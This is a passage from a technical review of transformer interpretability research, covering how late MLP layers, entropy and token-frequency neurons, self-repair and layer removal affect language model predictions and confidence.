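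Two further experiments avoid that problem. In one, which used questions about colours, the researchers replaced the late MLPs' outputs with their average over prompts in all four languages. The model then answered the German and French prompts in English. This result is expected if the stream mostly holds an English-leaning version of the concept and the late MLPs turn it into a German or French word.

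In the other experiment, they added the unembedding direction of a new English noun to the residual stream. When they added it at layer 26, the model produced the noun in the language of the question in 74.6 per cent of cases for shapes, and the English word in 4.6 per cent. When they added the same direction after the language heads had acted, the model produced the English word in 69.2 per cent of cases and the translation in 3.8 per cent. So the layers after 26 translate whatever concept reaches them, provided it arrives before the language heads act. If the MLPs only strengthened the leading token, the model would have produced the English word both times.

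Attention has already delivered the concept and the language here, and the late MLPs turn the pair into a word that the stream didn't yet favour. The language signal partly carries over to prompts without images. The researchers averaged the difference that the language heads make and added the resulting vector at layer 24 on these prompts. The vector from the shapes task switched English answers to Chinese every time, to French in 65 per cent of cases and to German in 60 per cent. The vector from the objects task worked equally well for Chinese but almost never for French or German.

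### When the answer is already in the prompt

Late MLPs should contribute less when attention can copy the answer from the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-J with questions like "Paul has 3 apples and 5 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The answer is a number, as in arithmetic, but it already appears in the question. The later MLPs' share of the effect at the last token was 8.7 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for arithmetic. Since the model and the measure were the same, the difference must come from the task.

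Arithmetic and finding a number also relied on largely different neurons. In layer 19, the researchers ranked the dimensions of the MLP's output by their effect and compared the top 400 for each task. The lists for arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared half their entries, while those for arithmetic and finding a number shared 22 to 23 per cent. Two such lists would share 9.8 per cent by chance.

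Merullo and colleagues saw a similar division in several models. Removing a set of later MLPs seriously harmed performance on tasks where the model had to recall an answer, such as a capital city, but did comparatively little harm when the answer appeared in the prompt, as when the model had to repeat an object's colour from a list.

When a model chooses between two options printed in the prompt, the answer is also already in the prompt. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) had the 36-layer Qwen3-4B choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They used 71 pairs of prompts with different time horizons and patched one component at a time between the two prompts in each pair. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 and then attention in layer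 21. A gradient-based estimate on other prompts gave similar results, with a sharp peak at layer 24 and a smaller one from layer 31 to 35.

This order fits the explanation that attention makes the choice and late MLPs strengthen it. But the order would be the same if attention delivered the time horizon and the late MLPs worked out which option suits it. Patching a late MLP copies its whole output, including anything it merely passed on from layer 24. Copying the layer-24 attention output while holding the MLP outputs in layers 31 and 35 fixed would help distinguish the two explanations.

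Steering experiments give some support to the idea that attention settles the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector for long-term preference to the residual stream and found that it worked best at layers 19 to 22. At its strongest useful setting, the vector raised the probability of the long-term completion relative to the short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. The effect fell sharply from layer 23 onwards, although a probe read the preference most accurately at layer 26 (99.2 per cent). If the late MLPs still had to make the decision, one might expect steering at layer 26 to work well. But later steering could also be weaker because the stream grows in magnitude with depth.

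It's also unclear how much the model reasons about time in this task. In a separate test, the researchers gave it a deadline that only the short-term option could meet. It chose the option that would pay out too late 47 to 53 per cent of the time, mostly because it chose by the options' position. Some of the components that affect the choice may therefore respond to position rather than to the time horizon.

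### The last MLP in GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from 0) on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of its neurons are active at most positions, and an eighth tends to be active when they aren't. When none of the seven is active, the eighth is active 94.7 per cent of the time and the MLP's output vector is 2.8 times as long as when all seven are active. Balogh describes this as routing, in which the neurons' on-off pattern marks which tokens need substantial processing. Neither computing the answer nor strengthening it describes this behaviour well.

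The eighth neuron indicates this state but doesn't control it, since setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent. Balogh removed the whole MLP's output to measure what it contributes. No layer follows this MLP, so the change in the prediction combines its direct effect with any rescaling by the final normalisation.

| Active neurons, out of seven | Share of positions | KL divergence caused by the MLP | Correct token's average probability, with MLP relative to without | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
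|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.414 | 1.15 times | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.315 | 1.05 times | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 0.238 | 0.97 times | 19.1% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.212 | 0.85 times | 10.1% |

The MLP raises the correct token's average probability by only 15 per cent even when it changes the distribution most, and much of its effect is on other tokens. It lowers that average when four or more of the seven neurons are active, as they are at about 85 per cent of positions. Balogh concludes that the MLP's contribution at these positions is noise and that the model could skip it.

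The last column supports the opposite conclusion, because removing the MLP raises perplexity at every level. Both results can be true because they use different averages. For example, if the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001 without the MLP, and 0.80 and 0.01 with it, the MLP lowers their ordinary average from 0.45 to about 0.41. But perplexity depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so the tenfold gain at the second position far outweighs the small loss at the first, and perplexity falls from 33 to 11. The MLP may therefore take a little probability from tokens that are already likely and give some to tokens that had almost none.

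The same difference between averages affects the headline figure for positions where none of the seven neurons is active. Removing the MLP raises perplexity there from 5.4 to 7.7, so the correct token's probability is 1.43 times as high with the MLP by the geometric average, but only 1.15 times as high by the ordinary average. Both figures are correct, but readers who see only one or the other could form very different ideas of how much the MLP helps.

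Balogh's follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (2026), gives another reason to doubt that the model could skip this MLP. At positions with all seven neurons active, the MLP lowered the correct token's probability by 2.0 percentage points on average. But it made the correct token the top prediction in 7,674 cases and displaced it from the top in 3,530, so the top prediction was right more often with the MLP than without it.

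The follow-up also divides the neurons into groups. Five that are active together favour common tokens such as "the", "in" and the comma. When the eighth neuron is strongly active, these five account for 54 per cent of the length of the vector the MLP adds, but setting them to zero raises perplexity by only 0.2 per cent. Ten others mainly lower the scores of wrong candidates, and removing them raises perplexity by 1.3 per cent, even though their outputs are smaller. Removing the entire MLP raises perplexity far more than removing these groups, so most of the MLP's value must lie in the roughly 3,000 neurons that Balogh could not interpret individually.

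Balogh then tested whether this MLP retrieves facts. For 160 factual prompts, he ranked the words in the vocabulary by how much those uninterpreted neurons contributed to each. The right answer was in the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per" ("second"). For a prompt ending in "France is", "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. He concludes that attention supplies the facts and this MLP strengthens or weakens what is already in the residual stream.

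The low ranks are good evidence against retrieval at this layer, but they also count against strengthening, because "Paris" should rank high in an MLP output that specifically strengthens it. For most of these facts, the last MLP seems to do neither, and it may affect the answer mainly by changing the logits of competing tokens.

Another experiment suggests that some late neurons lower the answer's probability. On 20 factual prompts, Balogh used an attribution method to find the 20 layer-11 neurons that seemed most responsible for the answer. Setting these neurons to zero raised the answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases on 17 of the 20 prompts. Many of the neurons favour function words, and the same ones appeared for nearly all the prompts. That would be odd if each stored a particular fact, though earlier work on another model had interpreted such neurons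 as stores of knowledge.

Neurons in this MLP can also push a single prediction in opposite directions. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already predicts "moon" before the MLP. Adding the output of the five neurons that favour common words first shifts the prediction towards "the", and adding the rest brings back "moon". Ten of twelve prompts showed this pattern. However, the researcher chooses the order in which the groups are added, whereas in the model all the neurons write to the stream at once.

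These results come from one small model and one kind of text. Balogh did not find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but the check he describes wasn't very informative. He looked again at layer 11, which is only halfway through the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, and at the neuron with the same number. There is no reason to expect neurons with the same role to have the same number in separately trained models. The follow-up predicts that the pattern will appear in the last layer of larger models, but this has not been tested.

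### Task, metric and model size

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. Late MLPs matter more when the pieces of information needed for the answer reach the last token separately and the model still has to combine them. In GPT-J, for example, they matter more for calculating a number than for finding one.

The measure can also miss a contribution. When Stolfo and colleagues applied their method to factual questions in GPT-J, the later MLPs accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the effect at the last token, and MLPs at the subject had a much larger effect. This may not conflict with the late "capital of" update in GPT-2 Medium, because the researchers swapped one subject for another and kept the relation the same. An MLP that writes the same "capital of" vector for Poland and China would score zero in this test, since patching its output from one run into the other would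 change nothing. Changing the relation and keeping the subject would be a better way to find such an update.

Model size mattered when Gandikota and colleagues repeated the language experiment on smaller versions of their model. With 4 billion parameters, patching the language heads changed only the language in 93.0 per cent of cases, and in 10.5 per cent when the last three MLPs were held fixed. With 2 billion parameters, patching the heads changed only the language in 23.7 per cent of cases. In another 55.7 per cent, the model copied the whole word from the other run, including the wrong shape. The language heads in the smallest model thus seem to carry much of the finished word too, which leaves the late MLPs less to combine.

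## How the final layers set the model's confidence

A layer can change how confident a language model is without changing which token ranks first. If it shrinks all the logits by the same factor, their order stays the same but the probabilities move closer together. Some neurons in the last MLP have this effect through the final normalisation, while others make common words more or less likely. Late layers can also change the answer itself, and sometimes replace a correct intermediate answer with a wrong one copied from the prompt.

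Suppose three tokens have logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.5. Softmax gives the first token a probability of about 0.86 and the others 0.07 each. If a layer halves all three logits, the gap between the first token and the others shrinks from 2.5 to 1.25, so the first token's probability falls to about 0.64 and the others rise to 0.18 each.

Researchers usually measure this kind of change by the entropy of the distribution:

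H = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, it rises from 0.73 to 1.31 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three tokens.

Making the model less confident can reduce its training loss. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. With natural logarithms, halving the logits in the example raises the loss by 0.30 if the leading token is correct and lowers it by 0.95 if one of the others is. Halving them therefore lowers the average loss whenever the leading token is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

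### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small have unusually long output vectors that barely change any logit relative to the other logits. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because increasing their activations changed the output's entropy more than increasing other neurons' activations did. Weight decay penalises long vectors during training, so these neurons probably do something useful.

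Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how they could affect the output. To find candidates, they calculated how much each output vector v favours some tokens over others:

LogitVar(v) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · v) / (‖u_t‖ · ‖v‖)

As before, u_t is the token's row of the unembedding. A low value means the neuron moves all the logits by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. An entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small has both a low value and a v with a large norm.

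This combination is possible because the unembedding maps some directions in the residual stream to almost no change in the logits. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank its directions by their effect on the logits, and found that the effect dropped to almost nothing after about the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the remaining dozen or so directions, which the researchers call an effective null space.

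Writing in these directions still makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation divides by the stream's size. If the stream has a length of 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the new length is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. The normalisation then shrinks the components the unembedding reads by about 11 per cent. In the example with three tokens, that would lower the top token's probability from 0.86 to 0.82. Halving the logits would take a vector of length 17.3. A neuron could also raise confidence by cancelling some of what the stream already contains in these directions, which would make the stream shorter.

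Calculating the neuron's direct effect with the divisor σ held fixed leaves out nearly all of this, even if the neuron lowers the top token's probability by several percentage points.

### Holding the scale fixed

To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text and measured the absolute change in the loss. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor held at its original value, so that the neuron could act only by changing the logits directly. The share of the effect that depends on the normalisation is

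share = 1 − (change with the divisor fixed) / (change with the divisor free)

If the ablation changes the loss by 0.05 normally and by 0.01 with the divisor fixed, the share is 80 per cent.

A test in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the last layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the divisor constant did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it.

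The share of these neurons' effect that goes through the normalisation was about 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. So neurons of this kind exist in several model families, but in some families most of their effect doesn't go through the normalisation. The share doesn't measure how strong a neuron is, because a neuron with very little effect can still have a share of 80 per cent.

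Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training, may explain some of the variation. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. With dropout, the unembedding gave even less weight to its weakest ten or so directions. This would let entropy neurons write to those directions with less direct effect on the logits, but they did not report whether the dropout version had more of these neurons.

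The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to act as a hedge. Stopping its activation from rising above average slightly lowered the loss where the model's prediction was right and sharply raised it on some confident mistakes. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. Limiting the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same two effects.

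### Confidence in repeated text

Repeated text is a good test of this kind of hedging, because a model can become very confident once it detects the repetition. Induction heads are attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. If the text then departs from the earlier passage, the loss can be very high.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. Loss and entropy both fell in the second copy, as expected, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then limited each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average in the first. For neuron 2378, this cut the entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident. Because the entropy was already low, the change in probabilities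 may be less dramatic than that percentage suggests. Limiting two of the other neurons slightly raised the entropy.

The signal comes at least partly from the induction heads. When the researchers forced one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token of the text, where heads tend to attend when they are inactive, neuron 2378 became much less active. Adding two more induction heads to the intervention brought the neuron's activity close to its level in the first copy. They got similar results for the neurons on phrases that repeat naturally in web text. In this case, attention detects the repetition, and a neuron in the last MLP moderates the resulting confidence.

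### General word frequencies

When a model has little information about the next token, it can reasonably give each token a probability about equal to its frequency in text overall. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M does something like this. The higher the entropy of its prediction, the closer the prediction was to the token frequencies in its training data.

They then looked for neurons that control this distance, which they call token-frequency neurons. Such a neuron adds an amount to each logit that is proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

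Δz_t ≈ c · log p_freq(t)

If "the" is 1,000 times as common as another word and c is 0.2, the neuron multiplies the probability of "the" relative to that word by about four. Unlike a change of scale, this can change which token is most probable. It also affects the whole vocabulary, whereas a suppression neuron affects a small set of tokens.

The test resembled the one for entropy neurons. The researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer, then restored the part of the logits that follows the log frequencies and checked how much of the effect on the loss remained. The effect shrank considerably for some neurons, which also strongly influenced how far the prediction was from the general frequencies. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B have such neurons too.

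Surprisingly, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M brings the prediction closer to the general token frequencies by lowering the logits of common tokens. This is possible because the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. If common tokens make up 80 per cent of text and the model gives them 95 per cent of the probability, lowering their logits moves that figure towards 80 per cent.

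In newer models, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this fallback to the unembedding itself. They found a single direction d in the stream that the unembedding turns into approximately the log frequencies of all the tokens. It exists in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, and the Pythia models acquire it early in training. Splitting the final normalised stream into λ·d and a remainder at right angles to d gives

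p(t) ∝ p_freq(t)^λ · L(t)

where L(t) is the contribution of the remainder. At λ = 1 the general frequencies count in full, at 0 they drop out of the formula, and below 0 they count against common tokens.

Across 200 passages from Wikipedia, λ was high at the start and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and it jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. It therefore depends on how much useful information the context provides rather than on its length. In Llama 3.1 70B, λ became negative once there was enough context.

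Liu and colleagues also found that reducing λ in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Increasing λ lowered the score, as did making changes of the same size along random directions.

On this account, a token-frequency neuron is a neuron that writes along d. Attention heads can also write along d, so the value of λ at the end of the network is not evidence that the last MLP set it. Even when λ is zero, L(t) can still be higher for common tokens, because the unembedding doesn't preserve the right angle between d and the remainder of the stream.

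### Entropy neurons in newer and instruction-tuned models

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found the same mechanism in Gemma 2 2B while studying features from sparse autoencoders. They took last-layer features that lie largely in the directions the unembedding barely reads, and removed the residual stream's variation along each feature's direction. Some of these ablations changed the output's entropy far more than ablating random features did. Freezing RMSNorm's divisor substantially reduced the change for the feature with the largest effect. Other features in the same directions had almost no effect on entropy, so writing to these directions isn't enough for a component to regulate confidence.

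Baroni and colleagues produced versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, which offer another check. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version with a constant divisor. A constant divisor necessarily removes the neurons' influence on the scale, but the result also shows that they had no other important effect. However, ordinary fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place also weakened them, so removing the normalisation may not account for the whole change.

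The version without normalisation was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large to be explained by the loss of the entropy neurons alone. Other parts of the network may also have relied on the normalisation.

Entropy neurons don't always have long output vectors. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons in Llama-3-8B that have the other two properties, a low LogitVar and an output mostly in the null space, but have shorter output vectors than other neurons.

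*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made every tested model more confident on every benchmark without a matching gain in accuracy. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, a Llama model's accuracy stayed at 82.2 per cent while the entropy of its answers fell.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, checked whether entropy neurons could explain the difference in confidence between base and instruction-tuned models. They compared the two versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and chose the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The base and tuned lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the difference.

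The neurons seem to survive instruction tuning, but comparing weights can't establish whether they still regulate confidence as they do in base models. A neuron with the same output vector has a different effect if instruction tuning makes the earlier layers activate it more or less strongly, and the researchers did not ablate the neurons or measure their effect. Their selection may also have missed the relevant neurons in Llama 3.1 8B if, as in Llama-3-8B, those neurons have short vectors.

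### Copying a wrong answer from the prompt

Changing the scale leaves the top token in place, but late layers can also replace it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models prompts containing solved examples, with either correct or incorrect answers, and decoded predictions from the intermediate layers. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers, then diverged sharply at a depth the researchers call the critical layer. From there on, accuracy after incorrect examples fell steadily, so stopping at an intermediate layer would have given better answers than running the whole model. Belrose and colleagues also found this with the tuned lens.

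Halawi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to "false induction heads", which are attention heads in the late layers that attend to the false answers in the examples and copy them. Ablating these heads made accuracy fall less. This is better evidence than the lens readings alone because it shows that particular late components help to produce the wrong answer.

The late answer is wrong only by the usual meaning of the task. If every example labels a happy review "negative", a model that continues the pattern predicts the text well, and the late heads are doing what training rewards. The early prediction may look more accurate because the model has not yet used the examples.

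Since entropy neurons reduce confidence in repeated text, they might also limit this kind of copying. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that state something false and then begin to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after the researchers set 12 entropy neurons in its last layer to their average activations. Most answers did not change. The table shows how often Phi-1.5 switched to the false answer in the prompt.

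| Original answer | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had learned in training | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither that nor the prompt's answer | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Ablating the entropy neurons clearly affected answers that matched neither what the model learned in training nor the false statement in the prompt. There is much less evidence that these neurons protect what the model learned against such a statement. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating them changed more answers than ablating about 99 per cent of random sets of neurons did. The figure was only 91 per cent for Mistral 7B and 92.5 per cent for Pythia 1.4B.

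A change of scale can't explain the switches either. The models always gave their top token, and dividing all the logits by the same number leaves that token on top (apart from the effect of small fixed biases that some models add). The ablated neurons must therefore also change some logits relative to others, at least enough to change the top token when the highest logits are close.

### Decoding from the difference between layers

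*DoLa* (2023), a method by Chuang and colleagues, uses the change between layers to choose the next token. It compares the prediction at the end of the network with one decoded from an earlier layer, and favours tokens that have gained probability in between. In its simplest form, the score of a token is

score(t) = log p_late(t) − log p_early(t)

A made-up example for "The capital of Australia is" shows how this can correct an answer.

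| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Ottawa | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "Sydney", which is still slightly ahead at the last layer. The difference between layers is larger for "Canberra", whose probability has quadrupled. But it is largest for "Ottawa", which is very unlikely at the last layer, so the comparison needs to leave out such tokens.

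Chuang and colleagues report that contrasting layers makes the output more factual. If so, the late rise in a token's probability carries information about the right answer that the final ranking doesn't fully reflect. But the late layers don't necessarily store the fact. In the example, the late rise of "Canberra" could come from an MLP that retrieves the capital, from attention that brings it over from an earlier position, or from layers that put an answer already in the residual stream into a form the unembedding can read.

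Some of the gain could also be unrelated to particular facts. The logit lens is biased at intermediate layers, so subtracting an early prediction raises or lowers the scores of whole groups of tokens, whatever the question. The GSM8K result of Liu and colleagues shows that a general shift away from common words can improve a model's answers without any comparison between layers. A useful control would subtract the earlier layer's average prediction over many texts instead of its prediction for the current one. Any gain that remained would come from the general shift.

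The method also depends on late changes being improvements. With the misleading examples that Halawi and colleagues used, the false answer gains probability in the late layers, so favouring late gains would probably make the error worse.

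## What happens when layers are removed or reordered

A language model usually keeps its top prediction when researchers delete one of its middle layers or swap the layer with its neighbour. Some models can lose almost half their layers and still do well on multiple-choice exams, although their arithmetic gets worse as soon as any layers are removed. Some researchers conclude that the second half of a model mostly refines a prediction that the first half has prepared. But later layers can partly make up for a missing one, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the missing layer contributed little.

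### Deleting or swapping a single layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They either deleted a whole layer, including both its attention and MLP, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

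Deleting or swapping layers did the most damage at the ends of the network. Doing either to the first layer left every model extremely uncertain about the next token. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, because it puts the token vectors into the form that later layers use. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

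In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, both layers still add to the residual stream, but the layer that now runs first no longer receives the other's output. If it relied heavily on that output, the swap should have done serious damage. Neighbouring middle layers therefore seem to depend on each other only weakly, at least for the top prediction. Swapping neighbours doesn't test whether a layer depends on one much further back.

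### How later layers compensate

Self-repair occurs when later components respond to an ablation in a way that offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it for attention heads as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing its contribution lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

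McGrath and colleagues found two forms of self-repair in their Chinchilla model. After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes raises the answer's logit more than it did before. Late MLPs, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lower it less when attention promotes that token less strongly. After ablations in the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The later the ablation, the more of the combined effect came from MLPs, which supplied almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

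This made-up example shows how such a response can hide a large contribution.

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Full model | One attention layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The attention layer | +3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Late MLPs | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.1 |

The attention layer contributes 3.0 to the answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.9, from 7.0 to 6.1, because the later layers make up for most of the loss. If the next-highest token has a logit of 5.0, the answer still ranks first, so a test that counts only top predictions would show no damage. Without the change in the later layers, the answer's logit would have fallen to 4.0 and the other token would have ranked first.

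In this example, removing the late MLPs from the full model would raise the answer's logit from 7.0 to 8.5. The MLPs may still help the model on average, because lowering the leading token's logit reduces the loss whenever that token is wrong.

An ablation can therefore show that a model can do without a component, but not how much the component contributes in an ordinary run. Researchers also cannot correct the result by assuming a fixed rate of repair. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text from the training data, and found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. There was hardly any repair on some tokens, while on others later components overcorrected and raised the correct token's logit above its value before the ablation.

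The final normalisation produces some of the self-repair without any head or neuron responding. Removing a component's output can shorten the residual stream vector, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, the normalisation enlarged the remaining logits at about 91 per cent of those tokens. They estimate that this mechanism may account for around 30 per cent of self-repair. They trace the MLPs' part to a small set of neurons that differs from prompt to prompt.

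It isn't clear why models self-repair, since no component goes missing in normal use. Chinchilla does it despite being trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause. Some self-repair may be a side effect of components that respond to the current prediction. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small lowers the score of a repeated word that is already likely, so it lowers the score less when other heads stop promoting that word.

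### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with other measurements on 16 models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed that a model works in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens, severe damage from deleting the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Works out meanings from context | A word-sense probe does best in the middle layers |
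| Prediction ensembling | Turns these meanings into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons become common and the logit lens becomes more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Removes what no longer helps the prediction | Suppression neurons become common and MLP writes grow |

Attention in the early layers favours nearby tokens and spreads out with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head attends from the last fragment of a long word to its earlier fragments, most strongly to the first, but doesn't do this when the fragments don't form a word. Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments are better evidence for detokenization than this attention pattern, because attention weights don't show what a head outputs. The shift away from nearby tokens is gradual, so it doesn't mark a clear end to the detokenization stage.

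To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Where it peaked, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so they conclude that the model has computed the word's meaning by then but not yet used it to predict the next token.

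The logit lens can't really support the last part of that conclusion. Lombardo and colleagues found that, in the middle of the network, it misses many final tokens that a trained lens can already recover. The middle layers may therefore have made more progress towards the prediction than the logit lens suggests.

Prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, start to appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at roughly 85 per cent of its depth. Logit lens predictions approach the final prediction fastest in the layers where the number of these neurons is rising. Lad and colleagues suggest that many such neurons act as an ensemble, whose combined output is more reliable than any one neuron's.

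Researchers trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than single neurons, and sometimes better than the model itself. But a classifier with more inputs usually does better, and these probes had to learn only one distinction, whereas the model has to choose among all tokens. The result shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but not that the model combines them as the probes do.

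In about the last tenth of the network, prediction neurons become rarer and are outnumbered by suppression neurons, which strongly lower the logits of a few tokens. The MLP outputs also grow larger in norm towards the end in all 16 models. To test whether these layers sharpen the prediction, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row (for example, layers 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). Repeating blocks in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final predictions, and repeating blocks at 80 to 90 per cent depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks.

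The late layers as a whole therefore seem to make predictions more certain. The test doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible, because the repeated layers contain prediction neurons too. But the late MLPs in Chinchilla often lower the leading token's score, and entropy neurons can make a model less confident.

Lad and colleagues say that the borders between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. They also can't explain why models differ, sometimes by a large amount. In the best-performing Phi models, for example, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25 per cent are suppression neurons, five to eight times the proportions in GPT-2.

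### Removing many layers at once

If late layers only refine the prediction, a model might work without many of them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole blocks of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they measured how much it changes the direction of the stream at the last token of a text:

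d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of h_l and h_(l+n))

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* removes the block of consecutive layers that changes the residual stream least, measured by the average angular distance between the block's input and output. It then joins the layers on either side and fine-tunes the model briefly on web text to repair the join. The chosen blocks are usually deep in the network, but the last layer changes the stream too much to be a good candidate.

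Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed fairly steady as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after about 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in Qwen models.

*ShortGPT* (Men et al., 2024) scores each layer separately by one minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream entering it and the stream leaving it. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026), pruning studies including *ShortGPT* report that 25 to 50 per cent of layers can be removed.

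However, the models' loss on ordinary text rose steadily with the number of layers removed, even after fine-tuning. Removing any layers also lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description.

Whether the model chooses an answer or generates text doesn't fully explain the difference. Its score on HellaSwag fell immediately, even though HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test. MMLU accuracy stayed level over a similar range when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, although it started at only about 43 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for direct answers.

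Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. This fits the causal tracing results, which place much of factual recall in early and middle MLPs, and Stolfo and colleagues' finding that MLPs after the middle of GPT-J write the results of sums. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts review several studies that skipped layers, swapped them or ran them in parallel. They report that models were robust to these changes in every study, with the notable exception of maths.

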